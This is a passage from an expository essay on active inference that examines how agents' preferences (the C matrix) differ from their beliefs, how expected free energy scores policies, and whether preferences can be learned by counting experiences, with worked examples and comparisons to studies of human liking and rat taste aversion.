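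People can gradually stop caring about something even when nothing goes wrong. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, each success makes a goal seem more achievable and so strengthens a person's commitment to it. On this account, a doctoral student whose experiments work and whose papers come out on time should become more committed to her goal. Many such students do finish the degree more committed than they began, but some discover halfway through that they no longer care about the subject.

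## Preferences stored apart from beliefs

Many recent active inference models store what an agent seeks apart from what it expects, instead of treating its goals as predictions. If the doctoral student's goal were a prediction that every success confirms, her loss of interest in her subject would be hard to explain. Junker and colleagues trace this separation of goals from predictions to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues and call it the preference version of predictive processing, as opposed to the optimistic version. In the optimistic version, an agent acts because a stubborn prior conflicts with what it senses. In the preference version, it works out where each of several policies would probably lead and compares those outcomes with the ones it prefers.

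### The A, B and C matrices

At each time step in these models, the world is in one of several hidden states, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Engineers call this setup a partially observable Markov decision process.

Imagine an agent in a corridor with two doors, each leading to a room with a red or a blue wall. Its model contains three sets of probabilities:

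- A links hidden states to observations, for example "if the wall is red, I will see red".
- B links each state to the next, given an action, for example "if I take the left door, I will end up in the left-hand room".
- C gives the outcomes the agent prefers, for example red with a probability of 0.9 and blue with a probability of 0.1.

The agent learns A and B by Bayesian updating as it moves around. The standard equations leave C alone.

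A preference can be written as a probability because, as Pezzulo and colleagues explain, the incentive value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability. With prior probabilities of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, the natural logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, so seeing red is worth about 2.2 more than seeing blue. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* does the reverse, using a softmax function with an adjustable sensitivity to turn the objective returns of different outcomes into prior beliefs. At a sensitivity of 1, returns of 2.2 for red and 0 for blue produce the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

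### Scoring a policy

The agent gives each policy a score, its expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G(policy) = KL[Q(o | policy) || P(o | C)] + expected ambiguity

Q(o | policy) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and P(o | C) is the distribution of observations it prefers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the preferred distribution and is zero when they match. This first term is called risk. Ambiguity is the agent's uncertainty about what it would observe even if it knew which state it was in.

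Suppose that the left-hand wall is equally likely to be red or blue, that the right-hand wall has only a 10 per cent chance of being red, and that both rooms are well lit. Someone who knew the colour of the wall would know what she was going to see, so there is no ambiguity. The scores are

G(left) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

G(right) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

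The agent then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax of −G:

P(left) = exp(−0.51) / [exp(−0.51) + exp(−1.76)] ≈ 0.78

The agent takes the left door with probability about 0.78 and the right door with probability about 0.22. If the scores were equal, each door would have a probability of one half, and an agent that drew its policy at random from these probabilities would still go through one of them.

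Now suppose the light in the left-hand room is so bad that the agent would see red half the time whatever the colour of the wall. Its forecast is unchanged, so the risk is still 0.51, but the ambiguity is now ln 2, or about 0.69. The score rises to 1.20, and the probability of taking the left door falls to about 0.64. The score is higher because looking would no longer tell the agent what colour the wall is. This penalty on uninformative rooms gives the agent a reason to explore as well as to seek red.

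Under the risk term, a door that always led to red would score ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, slightly worse than one that led to red nine times in ten, which would score 0. An agent that maximised expected value would choose the certain red. This agent tries to match the whole distribution in C, which includes a small preference for blue, so the risk term favours the door that sometimes leads to blue. The effect almost disappears if the modeller sets the preference for red at 0.999.

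### A preference for red in a blue world

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers red, dislikes blue, and does not yet know where either colour is. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that its world is blue. Learning this changes A but leaves the preference for red in C unchanged.

The preference may have no visible effect at this point. If every policy leads to blue with a probability of 0.99, every policy scores about 2.22, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Suppose a new door then opens, and the agent predicts a 90 per cent chance of red behind it. Going through scores 0, and the agent does so about 90 per cent of the time when the alternative is to stay with blue. An agent with only one set of expectations, adapted to its blue world, would have no such reason to go through.

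This gives a Humean account of the drought. The thirsty person can learn that the streams are empty, but she still prefers to be hydrated, so she takes whichever route offers the best chance of water. The notice on the tap changes her model of what drinking from it would do, and she can learn both lessons at full speed.

Junker and colleagues consider an agent a Humean creature if it can believe it is in one state while desiring another. In their view, C has two features of a desire. The agent uses it as a benchmark for choosing between policies, and it is independent of the agent's beliefs about how the world works. They liken the agent to a chess player who picks a move by comparing where it is likely to lead with where she would like the game to go. C could include judgements about which chess positions are good or which acts are right, not just bodily urges.

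C matters as a benchmark because without it the agent could not tell which forecast was better. Its independence from beliefs is less impressive. Most of these models have no rule for changing C, so it is independent of the evidence in the way that any constant is. A person's desires are independent of her beliefs in a more interesting sense, because they also change, often at different times from her beliefs.

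### Whether C is a belief

Many proponents describe C as a belief anyway. Junker and colleagues quote the 2015 paper, in which preferred outcomes are those "one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". They also quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, who treat a preference for a course of action as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. The three concede that this is "an apparently strange move" for anyone used to reinforcement learning, which keeps value and belief apart. Clark similarly treats desires as predictions in *Beyond desire?*.

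If C is a belief, the theory describes a mind that contains predictions but "neither goals nor reward signals as such", as Clark put it in 2013. Both sides call this picture a desert landscape. According to Junker and colleagues, Clark resisted it and Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it. Yon and colleagues see its appeal, since the same principles might then cover brains, bacteria and birch trees, but they think it leaves too much behaviour unexplained.

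Junker and colleagues reply that calling C a belief in the modellers' sense does not settle whether it should change to fit the world. The agent in the blue world has excellent evidence that it will not observe red, and this evidence does not count against C. A proponent might say that C means "given the kind of creature I am, this is what I expect to observe". On that reading, the agent has two expectations about what it will observe and corrects only one of them.

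In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) compare two ways to include an agent's preferences, C. Usually, C affects which policies the agent considers likely, but is not part of its model of how observations arise. In their alternative, C enters that model as a prior over future observations, so it also biases the agent's forecasts toward optimism. It does not affect the agent's view of the past.

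They tested both arrangements in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre. A reward is likely in either the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot leave either arm after entering it. A third arm has no reward but contains a cue showing which side the reward is on. With either arrangement, the agent visits the cue first and then goes to the correct arm, but the two agents' forecasts at the start differ. The agent with C inside its model expects to end up in one of the two arms that might hold the reward, while the other expects to go to the cue and stay there.

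Parr and Friston think people need such optimism. They write that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we did not believe we would end up eating dinner. A Humean would say that wanting dinner and believing that shopping makes it more likely is enough. Parr and Friston's own simulation favours the Humean view, because the agent that did not forecast a reward still set out for the cue and found the reward just as well as the one that did. People may still be optimistic, as psychologists have often found, but these agents did not need optimism to act.

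Treating C as an ordinary part of the agent's beliefs also creates a mathematical problem, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues describe in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The problem arises if a modeller assumes both that states produce observations in the same way in the preferred distribution as in the agent's model of the world, and that any given observation supports the same conclusions about hidden states in both. By Bayes' rule, the agent's prior over states must then be proportional to its preferences over states. Since each adds up to 1, the two must be identical, so the agent could prefer only what it already expected. Champion and colleagues find this pair of assumptions in some older presentations, including Parr and Friston's, but not in the 2022 textbook. Champion and colleagues avoid the problem by treating C as a separate target distribution outside the generative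 model.

Some proponents base the desert landscape on the free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps itself in existence will at least appear to minimise free energy. Junker and colleagues reply that this argument depends on how one reads the principle. If it means only that we can describe such things as if they minimised free energy, it applies to oil drops and rocks as well as people, and it does not rule out desires as part of how people minimise it. The desert landscape would follow only if every mechanism that minimised free energy excluded desires, and models with a separate C are evidence that some do not.

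*Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) addresses the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, the paper argues that some terms in expected free energy play the part that desires play in everyday explanations, even though modellers do not call them desires. This seems right for C. Similarly, an equation for a falling stone can include the stone's weight without naming it, by writing it as mass times gravitational acceleration.

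Yon and colleagues also saw that models of the future might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires. They pointed to models that predict states of the world separately from the actions an agent could perform, and found it tempting to call the first predictions beliefs and the second desires. In the corridor example, however, the prediction that the agent will take the left door depends on A, B and C together. It is a product of the agent's beliefs and preferences, which suggests that it is not simply a desire. Junker and colleagues consider identifying a selected policy with an intention, which fits this case better.

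Yon and colleagues also cite obsessive-compulsive disorder as a reason to keep beliefs and desires apart, because people with the disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Someone may feel driven to tap a door frame four times while knowing that this will not protect anyone. C does not obviously explain the urge, because if she expects tapping to change nothing, it should score no better than walking on. But Parr and Friston's model also includes a fixed bias towards some policies, called E, which does not depend on their outcomes. If tapping and walking on have the same score, and E gives tapping a probability of 0.9, she will tap nine times in ten. This supports Yon and colleagues' claim that one kind of state is not enough, though it suggests that more than two may be needed.

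Krupnik (2025) does not accept that the models have vindicated Hume. *Born to act* argues that active inference does not need a dichotomy between belief and desire. It defines desire as a series of inferences, from how the agent's feelings are changing in general to how much precision to give particular policies. This might explain why a person wants things more strongly on some days than on others. But as with other accounts based on precision, strengthening a policy does not determine which of its outcomes is worth having.

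### Where the score comes from

If expected free energy followed from the same principle as perception, the preferences in C would be part of the original theory. If modellers instead chose the formula because it produces sensible behaviour, they may have added preferences to a theory that had none.

Parr and Friston argue for the first view by reductio. Suppose a creature that minimises free energy did not expect to choose policies that minimise it. Because it acts on its expectations about what it will do, it would choose other policies, and so would not minimise free energy. This argument makes it reasonable that the creature should expect to keep its free energy low, but it does not establish that G is the right measure of future free energy. The most direct way of extending the ordinary formula into the future discourages the agent from seeking information, and one has to subtract a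 term for expected information gain to arrive at G.

Champion and colleagues ask whether a single definition of expected free energy can yield all four formulas found in the literature. Starting with risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the corridor, yields all four, but nobody has yet rigorously justified this starting point. Starting with risk over hidden states plus ambiguity can be justified by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but this yields only two of the formulas.

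Connecting the formulas also limits what an agent can prefer. Suppose an agent sees the right colour 60 per cent of the time and prefers to see red 80 per cent of the time. Even if every wall were red, it would see red only 60 per cent of the time. Working backwards from its preference gives impossible probabilities: a 200 per cent chance that a wall is red and a −100 per cent chance that it is blue. To avoid this, the agent's preferred frequency of seeing red must be between 40 and 60 per cent.

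The accuracy of the agent's eyes restricts its preferences only if the modeller wants preferences over observations and preferences over states in the same framework. Champion and colleagues emphasise that a model with just one kind can still score policies. A person can also want to see something more often than she thinks possible, so the restriction seems to be a problem with the derivation, not a limit on what she can want. It therefore need not contradict Lewis's slogan that any values can go with any credences.

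In a 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues make the formulas agree by assuming almost no random disturbance, so that observations reveal states nearly perfectly. As in the well-lit rooms, it then makes no difference whether the agent prefers to see red or prefers the wall to be red. Most creatures have worse information. For them, expected free energy is still best understood as a reasonable rule for choosing policies, and the preferences it uses must be supplied separately.

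### How the choice of C changes behaviour

In most simulations, the modeller supplies the agent's preferences (C). Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to choose them. They compared four versions of C in a simple task. An agent starts in the top left square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right square in four moves. It always knows which square it is in, but has to learn where each move takes it. Of the 256 possible sequences of moves, six succeed.

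Torresan and colleagues ran four types of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes. Some agents had a hard goal, with nearly all the preference on a single square. Others had a soft goal, which also gave some preference to other squares, depending on those squares' distance from the goal. Half the agents of each kind also had "goal shaping", in which C specified a different target for each step, marking out a route.

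| Version of C | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard goal, with a route | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft goal, with a route | Slower to learn, and some agents still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth |
| Hard goal, no route | At the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft goal, no route | At the goal 15% of the time |

The last two figures are shares of all time steps. Each episode had five steps, and an agent could reach the goal only on the last, so the maximum was 20 per cent. Without a route, both types improved at first, then did much worse around episode 50 before recovering. After that, at least 60 per cent of the agents reached the goal in most episodes.

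The agents with a route succeeded but learned less about the grid than those without one, which eventually found all six ways to the goal. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing all six might help an agent if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

The agents without a route also came to rate some failing policies above successful ones, because of the way risk compares distributions. Suppose, for illustration, that C gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A step that the agent is sure will end on a square other than the goal has a risk of 4.61. If the agent has no idea where it will be, the risk is only 1.91, because its forecast gives the goal some chance. A policy that it knows will succeed spends three steps on other squares and one at the goal, for a total risk of about 13.9. Four steps of an unfamiliar policy total about 7.6,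 so the agent rates that policy higher even if it leads nowhere near the goal.

Another term in the calculation penalizes unfamiliar policies, but it was not always large enough to correct this mistake. The agents usually succeeded anyway because they chose each move by adding up its support across all policies, instead of following the single most probable policy. Together, the successful policies gave enough support to moves down and to the right. The mistake also had a benefit, since trying an unfamiliar policy would teach the agent where it led.

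So two agents with the same goal can behave quite differently because of how a modeller has written it down. Torresan and colleagues compare this to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where a programmer also has to decide how much to reward partial progress. They think the two approaches have more in common than people often claim, and that both raise the question of where the preferences come from. They explain that the modeller has to specify C in advance because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. A few models let an agent learn C, for instance by counting the outcomes it experiences.

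In the standard models, someone who tries an unfamiliar drink and finds it foul can learn at once what it tastes like by updating A. She will avoid the drink afterwards if C already gave foul tastes a low probability. If C was neutral about that taste, it will stay neutral no matter how many times she drinks it.

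## Learning preferences by counting what one experiences

The simplest way for an agent to learn C is to count how often it experiences each outcome and prefer the outcomes with the highest counts. *Active Inference* (Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston, released in 2019 and published in 2021) compares active inference with reinforcement learning and contains an early version of this rule.

Strangely, the rule makes someone who tries a foul drink prefer foul tastes slightly more, because the mouthful adds one to her tally for them. The rule is still worth taking seriously because it is Bayesian updating applied to C. If it worked, an agent could learn what to seek in the same way it learns everything else, and Klein would be wrong that learning values requires a second kind of rule.

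### From a tally to a preference

An agent that does not yet know what it prefers can spread its confidence over many possible versions of C, and the usual tool for this is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive number for each outcome, and this number behaves like a count. When the agent observes an outcome, Bayes' rule simply adds one to that outcome's count. Averaged over all the possible versions of C, the preference for each outcome is its share of the total:

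preference for an outcome = its count / sum of all the counts

Suppose an agent on a frozen lake can end up on safe ice, with a frisbee or in a hole. It starts with a count of 1 for each outcome and then falls into the hole five times.

| | Safe ice | Frisbee | Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count after five falls | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Preference after five falls | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

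The larger the starting counts, the more slowly the agent learns. If each had been 100, five falls would have raised the preference for the hole only from 0.33 to 0.34. Starting counts therefore have the same effect here as the precision of a prior had in the earlier examples.

If a policy is certain to produce an outcome and the agent has nothing left to find out, the policy's expected free energy is minus the logarithm of the preference for that outcome. The softmax turns this back into the preference, so an agent with one such policy for each of the three outcomes would choose the hole three times in four.

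### The frozen lake

The simulated lake in *Active Inference* is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in a corner and has up to 15 moves. The frisbee is in one of two squares, and the hole is in the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, and the agent scores 100 if it reaches the frisbee.

At first the experimenters set the preferences by hand, at +4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole on a logarithmic scale, which makes the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole in C. An agent that learned by counting from equal starting counts of 1 would need nearly 3,000 visits to the frisbee, and none to the hole, to acquire a preference this strong.

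With these preferences the agent scored 99.88 on average when the frisbee stayed in one place and 98.90 when the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes. The reinforcement learning agents scored only about 65 with the swaps. The experimenters had given the active inference agent a hidden state for the frisbee's position, so it needed only one bad episode to infer a swap. They accept that a reinforcement learning agent with a similar model might do as well. The active inference agent preferred the frisbee throughout, so this success came from learning how to reach it.

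An agent with no preferences scored about 50 on both lakes. Falling into the hole reveals the frisbee's location as well as finding the frisbee does, so an agent that seeks only information has no reason to choose one square over the other. Another agent disliked the hole but was indifferent to the frisbee. It scored zero because either square might have had the hole, so it avoided both until its moves ran out.

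The experimenters then let agents learn their preferences, with starting counts of 1. Some agents could learn their preferences but nothing more about the lake. These agents came to seek whatever they kept experiencing, whether that was falling into the hole or finding the frisbee. Other agents, which could learn about both the lake and their preferences, explored at first but went straight to the hole after five trials. *Active Inference* describes such an agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

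Each agent kept a separate tally for every time step, so it learned to prefer safe ice for the first three steps and, after that, the square where it ended up. There were three possible scores (positive, negative and neutral), so if all five trials ended in the hole, the tally for each later step would match the table above. A policy's score adds up over its steps, so a modest preference of 0.75 at each of several steps can be enough to send an agent straight to the hole.

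### Stable and changing worlds

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) applied counting to larger environments with a method they called Pepper. They first trained a neural network to model the environment, then froze it so any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. After each episode, the agent counted what it had experienced, multiplied its new counts by a learning rate, added them to its tally, and used the updated preferences in the next episode. Some agents tallied the hidden states they inferred, while others tallied rewards, which they treated like any other observation.

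One environment was a 16-by-16 frozen lake with no reward for reaching the goal. When the lake never changed, agents that counted the states they experienced settled in a small part of it and became increasingly confident that they preferred to be there. When the map changed every 20 steps, they kept exploring and took long routes that differed between episodes. Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents learn firm preferences and satisfy them in a stable world, but stay unsure what they prefer and keep exploring in a volatile one.

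But when the map changed at every step, the agents went back to repeating themselves and headed for one of two places regardless of the map. A comparison agent that could not learn preferences also explored more when the map was volatile, so some of the exploration probably came from ordinary curiosity about the lake, which expected free energy already rewards, and not from unsettled preferences.

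The agents that counted rewards responded less clearly to volatility. Most of the lake's squares were neutral, so these agents mostly learned to prefer them, though some came to favour a square the experimenters had marked as a sub-goal.

The other environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured tiles on the floor. The agents learned to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents accumulated counts for grey walls and how few different states the room contained. The behaviour is very similar to sitting in a dark room, and critics of predictive processing had asked for years why its agents would not do that.

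Sajid and colleagues advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent, as in a self-driving car, because without a reward the designer loses the only clear way to specify what the agent should do. They also suggest that people may acquire preferences through this kind of learning that conflict with their objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

### Spaghetti every evening

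Junker and colleagues imagine one of these agents in an Italian village with a single restaurant. The diner does not understand the menu, so it orders a different dish each night until it knows what they all taste like. It then orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. The higher count makes it more likely to order spaghetti again, which raises the count further. Eventually the diner concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life.

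Suppose the menu has only spaghetti and risotto, both counts start at 1, and the diner orders each dish with probability proportional to its count, as the softmax implies. This is a well-known process called Pólya's urn, after a puzzle in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Spaghetti's share of the orders eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If the diner is more decisive, and orders in proportion to the squares of the counts, they eventually order only one dish. In both versions, the result depends heavily on what the diner happens to order on the first few evenings, and not on the food itself.

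Preferences also narrowed what the agents in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* experienced, but visiting a state did not make them like it. In the spaghetti example, each plate makes the diner more likely to order another.

The most serious problem with learning preferences by counting experiences is that it leaves out taste. Junker and colleagues point out that we prefer one dish to another because it tastes better, and that a purely Bayesian account of value learning cannot make this distinction. Other preferences, such as an aversion to pain, may need no learning at all.

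A defender might reply that the diner should count tastes instead of dishes, with one tally for "delicious" and another for "disgusting", but this works only if the modeller builds in a preference for delicious food. If both tallies start at 1, a week of disgusting dinners teaches the diner to prefer disgusting food. To avoid this, the modeller has to give "delicious" a large head start, say 99 to 1. The diner will then order well, because it already prefers delicious dishes and can learn which ones they are. But its preference comes from the head start. The diner learns only how to satisfy that preference, and the tally can only make the preference worse.

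The thirsty person has the same problem. If her count for being hydrated starts low, she will learn to prefer thirst during a drought, but if it starts high enough to outlast any drought, she has a stubborn prior again.

Junker and colleagues also ask whether the diner might grow tired of spaghetti. Forgetting would help a little. When Sajid and colleagues removed some of the accumulated counts in further experiments with Pepper, the agents kept exploring. But forgetting only returns the diner to indifference, while someone who has eaten spaghetti for a month may actively want something else.

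### Wanting what one does not expect

The last part of the objection concerns the separation between beliefs and preferences, which was supposed to be the main advantage of having a C. Junker and colleagues argue that if C and the agent's beliefs about the world draw on the same evidence and change by the same rule, they should converge. The diner will both like and expect spaghetti every evening, and it is hard to see how it could come to like one thing and expect another.

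This seems right about the long run but too strong about a single evening. The diner believes it will get risotto if it orders risotto, and spaghetti if it orders spaghetti and the kitchen has some. Its preferences, C, don't depend on what it orders or what the kitchen has. If the kitchen runs out of spaghetti tonight, the diner will expect risotto and still prefer spaghetti.

If spaghetti never returns to the menu, though, the preference will fade. The agent that preferred red with a probability of 0.9 and lived in a blue world kept its preference because its C was fixed. If it instead had a tally that started at 9 for red and 1 for blue, 80 sightings of blue would bring the counts to 9 and 81, and it would prefer blue with a probability of 0.9. It would then have little reason to enter a red room, even if one became available.

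People do sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. But this rule also implies that someone who serves a long prison sentence will come to prefer prison, which does not usually happen.

Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders must either keep a single Bayesian rule and give up on explaining how people revise their desires independently of their beliefs, or let the agent weigh the same evidence differently for C, which gives C its own learning rule. They prefer to treat C as a placeholder until someone specifies that rule. Active inference could borrow one from reinforcement learning, and the only obstacle they see is the ambition to explain the whole mind with prior beliefs.

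### Whether a hole-seeking agent has failed

*Active Inference* replies to the complaint that its agents learn the wrong things. It argues that an agent that seeks holes fails only by the game designer's standards. Under the theory, an agent succeeds if it maintains "a coherent phenotype", roughly a stable way of living, and persists over time, and the hole-seeking agent does both. The paper adds that an agent can reasonably prefer the outcomes it has been able to achieve, because its life in that environment consists of them.

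Part of this reply is good. Nothing in the simulation makes a frisbee better for the agent than a hole, so the agent has not overlooked anything by preferring the hole. A Humean has little basis for objecting to the preference itself, because if any values can go with any credences, an agent can know everything about the lake and still like holes.

The appeal to persistence is weaker. Falling into the hole ends an episode, and the agent then starts the next one unharmed. If each fall instead injured it slightly, the tally would still rise, and the agent would go on choosing the hole until it could no longer move. An outcome that kills an agent at once can be counted only once, but many achievable outcomes do their damage slowly, such as sleeping four hours a night. To steer the agent away from these, a modeller would have to give it a body with needs and a preference for meeting them, and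 that preference would again have to resist revision by counting.

A stable way of living is also a low standard. The agents that stared at grey walls met it, and so does someone with a long-standing compulsion she wants to be rid of. The reply describes how an agent can acquire a settled character, and some of what people care about may well begin this way. The person who came to care about fasting would have a high count for it, but so would the commuter for her crowded train. The counts don't distinguish what someone has come to value from what she has merely put up with.

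### Counting someone else's outcomes

The agent could instead learn its preferences from an expert's behaviour. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), Shin and colleagues describe an agent that does this and then acts to reach the outcomes that the expert reached. They relate this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what rewards would explain the behaviour.

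If an expert on the frozen lake finds the frisbee five times and the agent counts where each run ends, the frisbee has 6 of the 8 counts and a preference of 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for the five falls, but the agent learns a better preference because the expert already wanted the frisbee.

Even an expert's experience contains a lot that the expert doesn't care about. The shortest route to the frisbee takes three moves and crosses two squares of ice. If the agent counted every square on five such runs, ice would have 11 counts, the frisbee 6 and the hole 1, and the agent would learn to prefer ice. Keeping a separate tally for each time step solves this on the lake, but it would help less if the expert's timing varied.

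Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, built a robot learner that needs only five demonstrations. It learns its preferences, which are predictions of the states it should be in next, from the expert's demonstrations and its own successful attempts. A marker of 1 or 0 on each step turns this learning on for successes and off for failures, so repeatedly falling into a hole would not teach it to prefer holes.

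The robot also keeps an ordinary reward. Nguyen and colleagues define "preference regret" as the reward the robot predicts for the preferred course minus the reward it predicts for its present one. If the present course should earn 3 and the preferred course 5, the regret is 2, and the robot trains on a score of 3 − 2 = 1. If it matches the preferred course, the regret is 0 and the score is 5. The robot also gets a very small bonus for uncertain states. In their experiments, this agent outperformed the best existing methods for learning from demonstrations.

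Someone still has to decide what counts as a success. In Shin's method, the expert's aims determine C, and in the robot, the task's designer also influences it through the reward and the marking of successes. Importing values like this is common. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who test active inference on standard reinforcement learning tasks often treat the task's reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

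A designer may want a machine that works for people to have imported values, but copying values is not always enough. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, say that a computer's preferences should align with its user's but need not mirror them. Learning often involves short-term suffering for a later benefit, so a teaching program may have to prefer something the student would rather avoid in the short term.

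Imitation only partly explains how people learn values. A child plausibly starts to fast by copying her parents, but imitation does not explain how her parents came to care about fasting, or why she might later stop while they continue.

### Switching between preferences

Other recent models change an agent's preferences without counting how often it has experienced each outcome. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), an agent has several "value profiles", each a bundle of preferences and precisions tied to certain hidden states. The agent mixes these profiles according to its beliefs about which state it is in. When the fitted profiles had similar confidence in policies, they still reproduced context-dependent behaviour, so the difference between contexts could lie mainly in what the agent preferred or was disposed to do.

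*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao et al.) describes an agent that receives separate returns for several objectives and uses recent experience to update its estimate of how much each one currently matters. In simulated queues, mazes and movement tasks, it did better after a change in objectives than agents with fixed weights.

Both models respond much faster than a tally could, and neither treats frequent outcomes as good ones. They are closer to the dieter, who switches between priorities she already has. If an agent has never had a profile for liking bitterness, or a return that measures it, switching between the profiles or returns it already has will not give it one.

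### Do people like what they are used to?

People do seem to learn preferences by counting to some extent, which makes counting a more plausible approach. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like a stimulus more after seeing it repeatedly, even when nothing good accompanies it. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments supported the effect but found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in liking.

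*Preferences need inferences* (Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors, 2022) reviews this research from a predictive processing perspective. Some of the findings fit rather well with the idea that preferences come from counting experiences. How much people like a thing depends more on how often they have seen it relative to the alternatives than on the absolute count, as it would if preferences were based on shares of a total. One study reproduced the usual preference for familiar items only when it mixed them with new ones.

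Counting fits the shape of the effect less well. In a large 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, liking rose with repetition but then fell in most studies. In a tally of three outcomes whose counts each start at 1, the preference for a repeated outcome only rises, from 0.75 after five exposures to 0.94 after 30 and 0.98 after 97.

The exact curve is hard to establish. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain that ratings depend on which other items are in the set and on their order, and that each presentation changes the person whose liking the experimenter is measuring. Averages can also mislead, because every participant's curve might rise and fall while the average curve does not, or the reverse.

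People may also come to like things because they have chosen them, which is closer to the agent that infers what sort of creature it is from its own behaviour. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The second time, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

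In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in this design. Ratings are noisy, and a choice is further evidence about what someone liked all along. Suppose a woman rates two posters at 5, but her real liking is 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and on average her next ratings will be 5.5 and 4.5. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 1 although her liking hasn't changed.

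Experimenters can correct for this by having another group rate everything twice before choosing. If the gap grows in that group, the choice cannot have caused it. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the flaw, and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So Chen and Risen were right about the older experiments, but choosing does seem to change preferences moderately.

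In a 2010 experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to see. The screen actually showed no destinations, so the choices could not reveal what anyone already liked. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. The tally does not capture this difference, because the agents on the frozen lake count an outcome in the same way whether they chose it or slipped.

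Van de Cruys and colleagues propose a different account of how people can acquire preferences without reward. In their view, people like making progress in understanding something as it goes from unpredictable to predictable. A new piece of music is confusing at first, becomes enjoyable as the listener starts to follow it, and grows dull once it has no surprises left. This explains why liking rises and then falls, and why people so often seem to prefer things of medium complexity, which offer the best chance of progress. Experiments with infants, which measured complexity relative to what each child had already seen or heard, found this preference.

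This is a better theory than counting because it makes a preference depend on what each encounter does for the person, not just on the number of encounters. It also fits predictive processing, since progress here means reducing uncertainty. Its best examples are pictures and music. It explains less about food, where a single bad experience can put someone off. Someone who takes a mouthful of sour milk usually knows at once what it is and spits it out, even though she has nothing left to work out about it.

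## How animals revise what they seek

Animals learn to avoid tastes they enjoyed if they become ill afterwards. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. They have mostly studied it in rats, because they can control a laboratory rat's whole history with a food. This control lets them test whether an animal's values depend on how often it has experienced an outcome, on how the outcome affected its body, or on something else.

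### A single illness

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a tube, and every lick set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. When they later tested the flavour separately from the light and click, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, and the shocked rats avoided only the light and click.

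A Bayesian agent could also learn from a single illness if it began by assuming that food is much more likely than light to cause illness. Suppose it gives a new food a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and a light a 0.1 per cent chance. If the probability of illness is 0.9 after something harmful and 0.01 otherwise, one illness raises the chance of harm to 96 per cent for the food and 8 per cent for the light.

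The way animals revise what they seek is not compatible with learning preferences by counting outcomes. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, let 16 thirsty rats work for sugar water in a single half-hour session. Immediately afterwards, eight received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a later session with sugar water, both groups began working at similar rates, but the rats injected immediately soon slowed down.

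Suppose a rat's tallies for sugar water and illness both start at 1, and the rat takes 100 sips of sugar water and then falls ill once. By the counting rule, its preference for sugar water is then 101/103, or 0.98. The illness has hardly reduced that preference and has roughly doubled the rat's preference for being ill.

### Tasting the food again

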